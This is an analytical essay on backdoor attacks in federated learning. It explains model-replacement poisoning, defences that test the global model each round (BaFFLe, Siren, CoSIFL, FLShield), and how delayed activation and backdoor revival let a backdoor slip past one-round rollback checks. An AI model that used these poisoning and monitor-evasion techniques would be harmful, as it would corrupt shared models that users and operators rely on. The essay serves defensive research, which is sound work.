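# Do backdoors in federated learning show at once? The assumption of an immediate anomaly and what happens when it fails

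## Federated learning, backdoors and the checks made each round

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server holds the shared model. The clients train copies of it on their own data and send back only the changes, which the server averages. Google researchers introduced the method around 2016. Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones, and Apple has used it for Siri's speech recognition (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

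The server has no access to the training data, and in many designs any device can join. A malicious client can therefore send a change that plants a backdoor, or hidden misbehaviour, in the shared model. Some defences test the shared model after every round of training and undo the round if the model's behaviour has changed sharply. This works only if the damage shows in the same round as the malicious change. Whether it does depends on how the server averages the clients' changes and how much a tester can measure without knowing what the backdoor is.

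### One round

In round t the server picks m clients at random from a population of n and sends each of them the current global model, Gᵗ. Client i trains it briefly on its own data, ends up with a local model Lᵢ, and returns the difference Lᵢ − Gᵗ. That difference is the client's update. The server then adds a scaled sum of the updates to the old model. In the notation of Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*:

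Gᵗ⁺¹ = Gᵗ + (η/n) × [(L₁ − Gᵗ) + (L₂ − Gᵗ) + … + (Lₘ − Gᵗ)]

The global learning rate η sets how far the server moves the global model. If η equals n/m, the new global model is the average of the m local models, and a smaller η moves it only part of the way there. This averaging is called FedAvg, and it is the most widely used rule according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers. The original version gives more weight to clients with more data. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, weights every client equally, because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

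A single client normally has little effect on the global model. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, there are 100 clients, ten take part in each round, and η is 1, so the server multiplies every update by 1/100. Suppose one parameter of the global model is 0.50 and one client's training raises it to 0.90. That client's update of +0.40 contributes 0.004, so the new value is 0.504 if the other nine clients leave the parameter unchanged. With a plain average over the ten clients, it would be 0.54.

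Production systems dilute a single update far more. Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe a run on Google's earlier training system for its Android keyboard, Gboard, that used 6,500 devices per round. The same update would shift the parameter by about 0.00006 in a plain average of that size. The run took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, and 8.5 million devices contributed, so each device took part a little over twice on average. An attacker with one phone would therefore have very few chances to submit an update, and each update would by default have almost no weight.

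### Backdoors and triggers

A model has a backdoor if it gives an attacker-chosen output on certain inputs and behaves normally on the rest. The feature of an input that sets the backdoor off is the trigger. Researchers track two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right. Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, write it as

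backdoor accuracy = |{x in X* : f(x) = y}| / |X*|

where f is the model, X* a set of trigger inputs and y the output the attacker wants. If the attacker wants green cars labelled as birds, and the model answers "bird" on 90 out of 100 pictures of green cars, backdoor accuracy is 90%. Many papers call the same quantity the attack success rate.

A competent attacker keeps main-task accuracy high, since poor performance would attract attention. Only the attacker knows the backdoor inputs X*, so nobody running the system can compute backdoor accuracy. Published curves of backdoor accuracy over time therefore show a measurement that the operator of a real system would not have.

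Triggers are broadly of two kinds. Semantic triggers occur naturally in scenes or sentences, so nobody has to tamper with the input when the model is in use, and an innocent user can set off the backdoor without knowing it exists. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes, all of which the backdoored model labelled as birds. For a word predictor, one trigger was the phrase "pasta from Astoria is", and the attacker's chosen next word was "delicious". A pixel-pattern trigger is a small patch or mark that the attacker has to add to the image each time.

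An honest client might happen to have a correctly labelled photograph of a green car, and the backdoor would then show up as an ordinary mistake on that client's data. The chance of this is small, since CIFAR-10, the image collection used in these experiments, has 30 green cars among its 50,000 training pictures. The chance that an honest client has an image containing an attacker's private pixel pattern is effectively zero.

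### Model replacement

Dilution protects the global model against crude attacks. If a malicious client trains on mislabelled trigger examples and submits the result as any other client would, averaging cancels most of its contribution and later rounds overwrite the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this attack worked very slowly even when the server often selected the attacker.

In model replacement, the attacker compensates for the server's averaging of client updates. The attacker trains a model that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor, then enlarges the update before sending it so that the server's scaling brings it back to roughly the intended size. The new global model is then close to the attacker's, and one malicious client taking part in one round can be enough to achieve this.

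The method works best near convergence, the late phase in which further training barely improves the model. The formula adds up all the clients' updates, so the attacker hits its target only if the honest updates sum to roughly zero. Early in training they don't, because all the clients are learning the same common things, such as frequent words and basic shapes, and their updates point the same way. If nine honest clients each push a parameter by +0.30, their sum is 2.70, which moves the global model away from the attacker's target. Late in training, what remains to be learned is specific to each client's data. Some clients push the parameter up a little and others push it down, so their sum is close to zero and the attacker's update is almost the only thing moving the model.

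Operators often keep updating deployed models after convergence, so the period that favours the attacker can last as long as the model is in service. Convergence does help the defender in one respect, because an abrupt change in behaviour should stand out more when honest rounds barely change the model.

### Where a defender can look

A defender can try to detect an attack by inspecting each client's update before averaging or by testing the combined model afterwards. (Other defences change the averaging rule or the clients' training, which may weaken an attack without detecting it.) Inspecting updates would let the server drop a suspicious one before it does any harm, but this approach has two problems.

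The first is privacy, because an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model in which certain parameters change only if the user typed a particular word. Anyone who sees the update can tell which of those words the user typed. Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

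In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Say client A holds 5, client B holds 7, and their shared random number is 20. A sends 25 and B sends −13. Neither message reveals the original value, but the total is still 12. The real protocol does this for every pair and every parameter, with arithmetic that wraps around a fixed range so that each message looks like noise. It also removes the random numbers left over when clients drop out midway.

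Google used secure aggregation in training Gboard language models and Android's text-selection models, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Where it is in place, the server cannot compare one client's update with another's or tell which client sent an enlarged one. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a quantum version of the technique, still lists this inability as a limit on catching misbehaving clients. A protocol could in principle run the anomaly check inside the encryption, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues called doing so securely and efficiently a difficult open problem.

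The other problem is that honest clients also send unusual updates. Federated learning is meant to use varied data, and a client with rare data sends an update unlike the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of training on a global model that already had 91% accuracy, and 28 of the 100 clients still submitted at least one local model with 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected every such update would have ended up with a poor global model.

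Dao and colleagues tested six detectors that inspect updates, using a handwriting dataset divided by writer. In rounds with no attacker, the false-alarm rate was 39.3% for FLAME, 99.1% for BackdoorIndicator and 25.6% for DeepSight, which caught 93.7% of malicious updates in three of the five attacks. RFLBAT and FLDetector had lower false-alarm rates, 7.7% and 5%, but missed most of the malicious updates. FLDetector caught about 21% of them, and RFLBAT at best 32%. The sixth detector, a version of Krum, had no false alarms, but the benchmark supplied the number of malicious updates in each round, so Krum discarded nothing when that number was zero. These results suggest that existing update detectors make the operator choose between missing attackers and discarding unusual honest clients, though they don't show that a good detector is impossible. All six also need access to individual updates,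 which secure aggregation takes away.

Testing the combined model avoids both difficulties. The server already has that model, and an unusual client can stay in as long as the combined model still works as it should. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), for example, clients measure the global model's error on their own data and report only that figure, so the defence works alongside secure aggregation. In *Poison Egg* (2024), Tsutsui, Kaneko and Takamaeda-Yamazaki describe update checks as prevention and model checks as a cure. However, the combined model doesn't show which client caused a problem, so the server usually rolls back to an earlier saved model and loses all the honest work done since. Testing also requires labelled data. If the server has none, clients must act as validators, testing the model and voting on whether to keep it.

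In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted training data and sealed server hardware does the training. A client therefore no longer computes an update that it could enlarge, although it could presumably still send bad data. People outside the hardware see only what the approved program releases. Daly, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds. An outside monitor would have nothing to test between releases, so a check after every round would have to be part of the program. An operator also couldn't restart the program from a point before the latest release, because publishing a second noisy result for the same round would leak extra information about users. The backdoor experiments described here all use the older arrangement, in which clients compute the updates.

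### Entry, activation and visibility

Discussions of timing easily run together three different events.

- **Entry** is the round in which the server adds the poisoned update to the global model.
- **Activation** is the first round after which the global model gives the attacker's output on trigger inputs, so that backdoor accuracy is high.
- **Visibility** is the first round after which a monitor without the trigger could notice anything wrong, for instance a drop in accuracy on one class of ordinary images.

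With a successful model replacement, the backdoor enters the model and becomes active in the same round. If the attacker has preserved the model's ordinary behaviour well enough, the model can still pass every test on ordinary data, and the backdoor may become visible much later or never. Activation can also come later than entry, and it need not be permanent, since backdoor accuracy sometimes falls after an attack and then rises again with no further poisoning (backdoor revival). A validator who has correctly labelled trigger images can see the backdoor as soon as it is active, but most validators won't have them.

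The immediate-anomaly assumption is that a poisoned update changes the global model's measurable behaviour in the round in which it enters, so that the delay, the number of rounds from entry to visibility, is zero. Tsutsui and colleagues note that rolling back by one round "assumes that anomaly occurs right after the attack". The assumption has two parts, that the poisoned update disturbs ordinary behaviour at all and that it does so at once. BaFFLe, a defence built on client votes, depends on both. The reputation system in *Fast, Private, and Protected* also depends on both, though less obviously. It uses the current model's error to adjust the reputations of the clients who took part in the previous round, so if the error rises late, it penalises the wrong clients.

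Rollback removes a poisoned update only if the anomaly appears in the round the update enters. Suppose a monitor detects a jump from Gᵗ to Gᵗ⁺¹ and the server restores Gᵗ. If the poisoned update entered in round t, Gᵗ predates it and is free of it. If the update entered in round t − 1, it is already part of Gᵗ, so the server discards a round of honest work and restores the poisoned model.

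## How defences came to rely on an immediate anomaly

The design of BaFFLe shows how a defence comes to depend on an immediate anomaly. Andreina and colleagues wanted a check that would work alongside secure aggregation, so they had to give up on keeping poisoned updates out. They settled for the "milder security objective" of detecting a successful backdoor so that honest participants could react.

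Defenders who do not have the trigger must look for a side effect of the backdoor on ordinary data, which requires some idea of how the model normally behaves. In federated learning they can get this easily from earlier global models, because after the first few hundred rounds each one differs only a little from the one before. Andreina and colleagues therefore compared each model with its predecessor. They expected the error rate of each class to stay roughly the same in honest rounds, and "a freshly injected backdoor" to raise the error rate of one or a few classes. This comparison works only if the harm appears in the round being compared.

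### How BaFFLe judges a round

Suppose the clients' updates have just turned Gᵗ into Gᵗ⁺¹. The server picks n clients at random as validators and sends them Gᵗ⁺¹ together with the last ℓ + 1 models it accepted. The number ℓ is the look-back window. Each validator runs all these models on its own labelled data D and counts the mistakes in two ways. For a model f and a class y:

source-focused error S(f, y) = |{x in D : x belongs to y and f(x) ≠ y}| / |D|

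target-focused error T(f, y) = |{x in D : x does not belong to y and f(x) = y}| / |D|

If a model starts to label cars as birds, the source-focused error for cars and the target-focused error for birds both rise. For each pair of consecutive models f and f′, the validator computes the changes S(f, y) − S(f′, y) and T(f, y) − T(f′, y) for every class. With ten classes this gives 20 numbers, which the validator treats as one point in a 20-dimensional space. A window of 20 gives 20 points from past rounds, and the step from Gᵗ to Gᵗ⁺¹ adds the newest point.

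The validator then checks whether the newest point is an outlier using the Local Outlier Factor, a standard measure that compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around that point's nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and higher values mean it is more isolated. BaFFLe uses the nearest ℓ/2 points as neighbours. The validator votes to reject if the newest point's factor exceeds the average factor of the last ℓ/4 accepted changes, which is five changes for a window of 20.

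In an invented example, a validator holds 100 images: 40 cars, 30 birds and 30 ships. The old model gets ten wrong. An attacker then plants a backdoor that makes the new model classify certain cars as birds. As a side effect, the new model also mistakes a few ordinary cars for birds.

| | Car | Bird | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-focused error, old model | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Source-focused error, new model | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
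| Change (old minus new) | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Target-focused error, old model | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Target-focused error, new model | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Change (old minus new) | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

The new model also gets ten images wrong, so its overall accuracy is still 90%, and a monitor that tracked only overall accuracy would detect no change. BaFFLe checks for shifts in the errors of individual classes. Together, the six changes put the newest point about 0.05 from zero, where the points from quiet rounds cluster. If those earlier points lie about 0.015 from one another, the newest one has an outlier factor of a little over 3, and the validator votes to reject the model.

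If at least q validators (the quorum) vote to reject Gᵗ⁺¹, the server discards it and starts the next round from Gᵗ. Otherwise Gᵗ⁺¹ joins the accepted models. If M of the n validators are malicious, q must be larger than M, so that the malicious validators can't reject a clean model on their own, and no larger than n − M, so that the honest ones can reject a poisoned model without them. With ten validators, three of them malicious, q can be from 4 to 7. Honest validators also make mistakes, since some hold few images of the affected classes. In one set of tests, up to half of them misjudged a poisoned model, and with an error rate that high, BaFFLe tolerates at most three malicious validators in ten.

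In the experiments, the clients chosen for training also act as validators, which saves a round of messages. They judge the model they have just received and send the verdict with their own updates, so it arrives a little late but still applies to the right model. Sending the history adds more traffic, about 200 MB per selected client for a window of 20. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression would cut this to about 20 MB.

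### What the tests found

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on two image collections with ResNet18, a common image classifier. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, among 3,550. In each round, ten clients trained the model and ten validated it. A single malicious client used the model-replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they reused the backdoor triggered by cars in front of stripes, and none of the validators held such pictures. On FEMNIST the attacker redirected a whole class of characters to another class, a much cruder change that ought to be easier to detect.

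The main tests began with a model that had passed 90% accuracy after 10,000 clean rounds. Another 20 clean rounds filled the window. The attacker then attacked at rounds 30, 35 and 40, and the run ended at round 50. The table gives the results when the server voted with the clients and the quorum was five. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between clients and server.

| Window | CIFAR-10, false alarms | CIFAR-10, missed attacks | FEMNIST, false alarms | FEMNIST, missed attacks |
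|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1–3.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–3.2% | 0–20% | 0% | 0–10% |

At a window of 20, BaFFLe caught every attack in these tests with few false alarms. The voting helped a good deal. When the server judged CIFAR-10 models alone with a window of 10 or 20, it raised a false alarm in 11 to 19% of clean rounds. But each configuration ran only five times with three injections per run, so the miss rate of zero is based on at most 15 attacks. A defence that misses one attack in ten would catch all 15 about a fifth of the time.

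Quorums of 5 to 7 gave the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms on CIFAR-10. The choice of quorum made no difference on FEMNIST, because every validator detected the attack.

The check missed every attack on FEMNIST at a window of 10 but caught the same kind of attack every time at a window of 20. The damage was therefore visible in the round it happened, so delay doesn't explain the misses. Andreina and colleagues suggest that ten past changes were too few to compare with. On CIFAR-10, the problem was a longer window. At 30, clients voting without the server missed between 20 and 60% of attacks, perhaps because the history contained too many small outliers. A check can therefore miss a backdoor even when the immediate-anomaly assumption holds.

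An operator who didn't know when the attacks took place would also have had trouble noticing the problem, because the FEMNIST system raised no false alarms at a window of 10 and so would have looked ideal. Andreina and colleagues knew the timing of the attacks, and they chose a window of 20 for their later tests after seeing these results.

The BaFFLe paper also tests an adaptive attacker, who knew the method, the window and the quorum and shaped each update to pass the test on the attacker's own data. The full version of BaFFLe caught every attempt. The server alone missed a third of them in two of the three data splits, and the clients alone missed 11% in one split. The results probably differ because an attacker can't see the validators' private data and so can't be sure of passing their tests. But this attacker tried only to keep the change small in the round of the attack, not to postpone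 it. The result is therefore good evidence that BaFFLe resists this kind of evasion, but it doesn't show whether BaFFLe would catch delayed damage.

All of these are results of their time. They date from 2020, use small images, and concern an attack published in 2018.

### Where timing enters

In BaFFLe, validators vote only on the newest change to the model. They use the older models in the 20-round look-back window to establish how much the errors usually move. If the errors jump some rounds after the poisoning, the validators reject the wrong round.

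BaFFLe also treats every accepted model as clean, which gives the validators very little chance to correct a mistake. Suppose the poisoned model in the example had passed the vote. In the next round, it becomes the old model in the comparison. If the new model still gets seven cars wrong, the source-focused change for cars is 0.07 − 0.07 = 0, and the round looks normal because both models show the same side effects of the backdoor. Unless those side effects change again, BaFFLe can catch the backdoor only in the round it enters.

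The response to an alarm also assumes that a backdoor causes an immediate anomaly. The server discards one round and assumes this removes the backdoor completely. It doesn't retest the restored model, because that model passed a vote earlier.

None of this is a flaw in BaFFLe when an attack does immediate damage, as the tested attacks evidently did, but a defence may not always be able to count on that.

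### The case for trusting early models

BaFFLe uses the models it has already accepted to judge each new one, so the first of them must be free of backdoors. It can't easily start at round one, because the model changes so fast early in training that honest updates look suspicious, and rejecting them would slow training down. This leaves a long period at the start when an attacker can poison the model undetected.

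Andreina and colleagues argue that leaving early rounds undefended does little harm because early backdoors don't last. They trained a model from scratch for 800 rounds and let the attacker poison it at rounds 100 and 300, with no defence running. They switched on BaFFLe between rounds 500 and 530, and the attacker attacked about ten more times up to round 680. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell sharply within a round of each early injection. It also fell on FEMNIST, though less clearly, because that model converged more slowly. BaFFLe caught all the later attacks except one on FEMNIST.

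The proposed explanation is that an immature model is still changing so much that it quickly forgets the backdoor. This is plausible and supports starting the defence late, but it doesn't cover a backdoor inserted near convergence, when the model changes slowly and model replacement works best. An operator who switches BaFFLe on for a mature model therefore can't assume that the model has forgotten earlier backdoors.

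The experiment also didn't test a poisoned history. A window of 20 starting around round 500 reaches back only to about round 480, long after the second early injection. In the main tests, the history was clean by construction. The experiments therefore don't show how well BaFFLe would evaluate a new round if several of its recent reference models carried an active backdoor.

### Other defences that judge the global model

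*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a systematisation of the field, classifies defences by when and where in training they act. Classifying them instead by when the harm has to become visible for them to work puts several later systems in the same group as BaFFLe.

*Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives every client an alarm. Each client sets aside a little of its data for testing and keeps the local model it trained in the previous round. When a new global model arrives, the client tests both. If the global model isn't better than the old local one by a set margin, the client raises the alarm and trains from its own model instead. Malicious clients may raise false alarms, so the server checks the alarms with its own small test set. If it decides the global model is poisoned, it restores the previous one and adds only the updates it considers benign.

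Siren explicitly assumes that poisoning causes an immediate anomaly. According to Guo and colleagues, the mechanism guarantees that "a poisoned global model always triggers benign clients to alarm". If no client raises an alarm, the server continues. If a poisoned update gets in during that round, Guo and colleagues expect benign clients to notice it in the next model they receive.

That expectation fits the attacks they tested. In sign-flipping, malicious clients reverse the direction of their updates; in label-flipping, they train on wrong labels; and in what Guo and colleagues call targeted model poisoning, they ruin the model's performance on one or more whole classes. All three lower accuracy on ordinary test images. With four of ten clients malicious and data spread evenly, Siren reached 90.94% accuracy on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST under sign-flipping, compared with 91.46%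 with no attack. This is strong evidence that an accuracy alarm stops attacks on accuracy, but it doesn't justify saying "always" about a backdoor that doesn't affect how the model classifies ordinary images.

Siren's comparison also has a weakness like BaFFLe's. A client usually starts its local training from the previous round's global model. If that model was already poisoned, the local model may have inherited the poison, so the client may be comparing two affected models. Guo, Wang and colleagues later combined the alarms with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the clients' data, in *Siren+*.

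*CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) uses much the same alarm and pays clients partly according to how reliable their alarms are. A client raises the alarm when the global model scores more than a fixed proportion below the client's stored local model. If that proportion is 5% and the local model scores 80%, the threshold is 76%. When the server accepts the alarm, it returns to the previous global model.

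Xie and colleagues treat the absence of an alarm more cautiously than Siren does. They acknowledge that the model may still be "compromised but not yet detected", and they leave further checking to the next round. Meanwhile, the server treats the model as safe and builds on it. If the harm appears one round later, the server goes back one round, to the same possibly compromised model, so CoSIFL's recovery does not account for the late detection that its checks allow for.

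The payments could make a subtle backdoor even harder to detect. To decide whether an alarm is genuine, the server compares the accuracy of the clients that raised it with that of the clients that stayed silent. If one honest client notices a problem that doesn't affect the others, and the silent clients' models score as well as its own, the server will rule its alarm false.

A different idea is to follow the model's error over a longer period. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) looks for deviations in how the loss, a measure of error, develops over time. A trend might in principle reveal slower damage than a comparison of two rounds does. The tests used MNIST digits and clients that manipulated their losses, though, so they don't show how the method handles a backdoor with little effect on ordinary data. (The simplified validator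 defence that Tsutsui and colleagues used as a target for delayed damage belongs with BaFFLe, since it compares each model with the last and rolls back one round.)

### Moving the check before averaging

Some critics object that BaFFLe can disrupt training even when detection works. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who poisons every round can make the global model fail every test, which stops training. As a rough illustration, suppose 5% of clients are malicious, each attacks whenever the server selects it, and ten clients train per round. About 40% of rounds will contain at least one poisoned update, and a perfect detector would discard all of those rounds, including the honest clients' updates. With 20% malicious clients, it would discard nearly 90% of rounds.

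FLShield tests clients' updates before the server combines them. To protect privacy, the server blends each update with similar ones, or averages clusters of updates, and sends these blends to validators. The validators measure how much each blend changes the loss on each class compared with the previous global model. The server ranks the blends by their results on their worst class and combines only the updates behind the top half. Filtering out an attack this way avoids discarding the whole round or rolling back the model later.

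This method still assumes an immediate anomaly, though in a slightly different place. It can screen out a poisoned blend only if that blend performs worse than its rivals on ordinary data when tested. A blend that still performs well on ordinary data can pass, regardless of how it affects the global model later. Kabir and colleagues report good results against backdoors as well as cruder attacks, so backdoors evidently do sometimes reduce ordinary performance, but the method works only if that reduction appears immediately.

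Defences that inspect the updates themselves depend on the poisoned update looking odd when it arrives, though the global model may still behave normally. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs each client's model on a set of clean samples, records how similarly the model responds to each pair of samples, and excludes clients whose patterns are outliers. Like BaFFLe, the method uses the Local Outlier Factor, but it compares clients within the same round, so it needs no clean history of global models. Its average detection score (F1, which combines misses and false alarms) was 97.6% across 30 attack configurations. Zhang and colleagues also object that BaFFLe needs extra training rounds because it drops suspicious models, and that a careful attacker could match honest clients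 on the validation data.

This approach has many variations. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), sealed hardware on the clients examines the hidden layers of each submitted model, and the clients vote on which ones to exclude. *Coward* (2025) gives the server a full view of all the submitted models. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) scores 22 structural features of each update and needs no trusted data, whereas in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) the server probes each update with a small clean dataset. All of these defences decide before averaging, so a late anomaly can't lead them to undo the wrong round, but they have no later check on the effects of an update they let through.

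*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a defence that doesn't need ordinary accuracy to fall but may still depend on when the backdoor becomes active. It is designed for decentralised learning, in which clients exchange updates directly without a server. Each client tries to reconstruct a trigger from every update it receives. It then asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar one, and rejects the update if enough of them did. In the experiments this cut backdoor accuracy from over 70% to below 7%. But a client can presumably reconstruct a trigger only if the received model already responds to it, so a backdoor that became active later could escape ARGUS too.

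A few defences act on every round, whether or not anything looks suspicious, so they don't depend on when an anomaly appears. In the classification of Dao and colleagues, these include adding random noise to the global model after averaging and, where the server has clean data, pruning or otherwise repairing the model. These methods have to weaken any backdoor without first detecting it.

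## What ordinary attack experiments show about timing

Researchers who test backdoor attacks usually record backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy after every round. Few set out to study timing, but these measurements are the most direct evidence on the immediate-anomaly assumption. Backdoor accuracy shows when a backdoor becomes active, and main-task accuracy roughly indicates whether anyone without the trigger could have noticed it.

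### The round of the attack

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. After five clean rounds, one malicious client submitted a single update using model replacement, and backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100%. Training then continued for 95 rounds with no further poisoning. In a word-prediction test with more than 83,000 simulated clients, one update planted ten trigger phrases, and backdoor accuracy immediately reached at least 90% on each.

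These backdoors were active in the round they entered, but main-task accuracy didn't change in the tests with one backdoor. With ten phrases, it fell by less than 1%, which is small compared with its usual variation between rounds.

Later experiments did find a dip. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers for four image datasets, again with 100 clients and ten per round. The trigger was a 24-pixel patch, tried in eight shapes, and the table gives averages over all eight.

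| Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, attack round | Backdoor accuracy, 100 rounds later | Main-task accuracy, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9% | near 0% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.8% | near 0% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 99.8% | nearly 70% | 78.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 99.7% | near 0% | 27.5% |

(The published attack-round results for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are identical for all eight patches, so one set is probably a copying error.)

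Main-task accuracy dropped substantially in the attack round on all four datasets, most of all on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. It then largely recovered on all but Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy was 27.5%, compared with about 53% in a separate test in which the attacker didn't enlarge the updates.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, saw a similar dip and rebound on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Backdoor accuracy was still 99.5%, 79.5% and 57.8%, respectively, 120 rounds after the attack. They call the attack single-shot because each malicious client sends only one poisoned update, but there were 14 such clients and the poisoning took 14 rounds, so the dip can't be attributed to one update. Dao and colleagues report a clearer case in the BackFed benchmark, where they attacked ALBERT, a small language model that sorted tweets by sentiment. Main-task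 accuracy fell by more than 3% in the first poisoned round and gradually recovered while the attack went on.

The dips are the best support in this literature for the assumption of an immediate anomaly. They are also a reason to check the model often, because they are temporary and an operator who tested it only every 50 rounds might have missed some of them.

The type of trigger may partly explain why the 2018 experiments showed no dip in accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly used semantic triggers. When they tried a pixel pattern, they needed far more ordinary training images to stop the model from labelling nearly everything as a bird, so pixel patterns may be harder to add without side effects. Steady overall accuracy also doesn't rule out an immediate anomaly, since BaFFLe's class-by-class check later detected the same attack with the striped-wall trigger.

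Liu and colleagues also report a case in which the backdoor activated well after it was inserted. The malicious updates were so large that they disrupted the whole model. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, and the backdoor failed too. Honest training then restored both over many rounds. Only the activation was delayed. Any monitor would have noticed the collapse, so a prompt rollback would have removed the backdoor before it worked at all.

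### Backdoor revival

The 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment also produced a backdoor revival, in which backdoor accuracy fell after its initial jump and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two reasons for this.

The first is that the loss, which measures how badly the model does for each setting of its weights, is not convex. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so honest training would return the model to much the same place wherever the attacker had put it. A neural network's loss has many separate valleys, only some of which contain models with the backdoor, and the valley where training ends depends on where it starts.

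The second reason is the difference in learning rates. The attacker uses a low learning rate to find a backdoored model close to the current global model. Most models immediately around the backdoored one don't have the backdoor. Honest clients use a higher learning rate, so their first few rounds move the global model out of the small region where the backdoor works, and backdoor accuracy drops. But the attack has shifted the global model towards the backdoor, so when training converges again, it is likely to reach another model that has it.

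In an invented example, a model has a single weight, and the backdoor works when that weight is between 2.0 and 2.2 or between 3 and 5. The clean model's weight is at 1, a local minimum of the training loss. The attacker moves the weight to 2.1, where the backdoor works. Honest training then moves it to 2.6, where the backdoor fails, and on to the next local minimum at 3.5, where it works again. Without the attack, the weight would have stayed near 1.

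Word-prediction models showed no such fall. About 94% of their weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its data. If hardly any honest client writes about Astoria, the weights for that word stay where the attacker left them, so the model does not move away from the backdoor early on and return to it later.

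The revival is fairly well established for CIFAR-10, because Nguyen and colleagues also saw it. Their backdoor accuracy fell for about 20 rounds and then climbed to nearly 70% by round 100. This second result is useful because they measured backdoor accuracy by adding their patches to the test images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had measured it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so a small shift in the model could have moved the whole score.

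The explanation is less certain. In the 2024 experiments the attacker used a lower learning rate than the honest clients on all four datasets, yet only CIFAR-10 showed a revival after a single attack. A lower learning rate may therefore be necessary for a revival, but it is evidently not enough. The network doesn't explain the difference either, since the Tiny-ImageNet model was also a ResNet18. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the characteristics of CIFAR-10 but don't say which ones.

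Backdoors don't always recover, even on CIFAR-10. In another test, eight independent attackers each poisoned one round, ten rounds apart. Thirty rounds after the last attack, accuracy on all eight backdoors was close to 0%, including the first, which had had about 100 rounds to recover. The later attacks may have overwritten the earlier ones. When eight attackers instead poisoned every round for 100 rounds and then stopped, backdoor accuracy dropped sharply, then gradually recovered.

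None of this is a delayed anomaly in the strict sense. The backdoor was active from the start, and a monitor without the trigger would have seen neither the fall nor the rise. What revival undermines is the link between a change in behaviour and the latest update, on which a one-round rollback depends. Suppose a validator happens to have trigger images and first tests them as the backdoor is coming back. The change from the previous model is real, but every client in that round was honest. Going back one round would not remove the backdoor. (Tsutsui and colleagues later exploited revival deliberately to postpone visible damage.)

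Low backdoor accuracy some rounds after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. An experimenter who stopped the CIFAR-10 runs after 20 rounds would have concluded that the model was losing the backdoor.

### Conditions that change the timing

Several conditions affect how fast a backdoor takes hold and how long it lasts, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

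**Stage of convergence (tested).** Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same phrase at different points of a 10,000-round run. Backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Liu and colleagues likewise found that early poisoning produced weaker and shorter-lived backdoors on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 it also held back main-task accuracy, which an operator could notice but mistake for slow training.

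**The server's learning rate, η (tested).** Dao and colleagues found that a high rate made a repeated attack take hold sooner, but also made the model forget it sooner once the attack stopped. With a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took hold more slowly and lasted longer. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. A low rate probably also makes the attack harder to detect with a per-round check, because it spreads the same damage over more rounds, but none of these studies measured this.

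Bagdasaryan and colleagues state that a higher attacker learning rate would prevent the initial fall in backdoor accuracy but make the update more conspicuous. This is mostly conjecture, because their main experiments used one attacker rate for each task and so don't isolate its effect.

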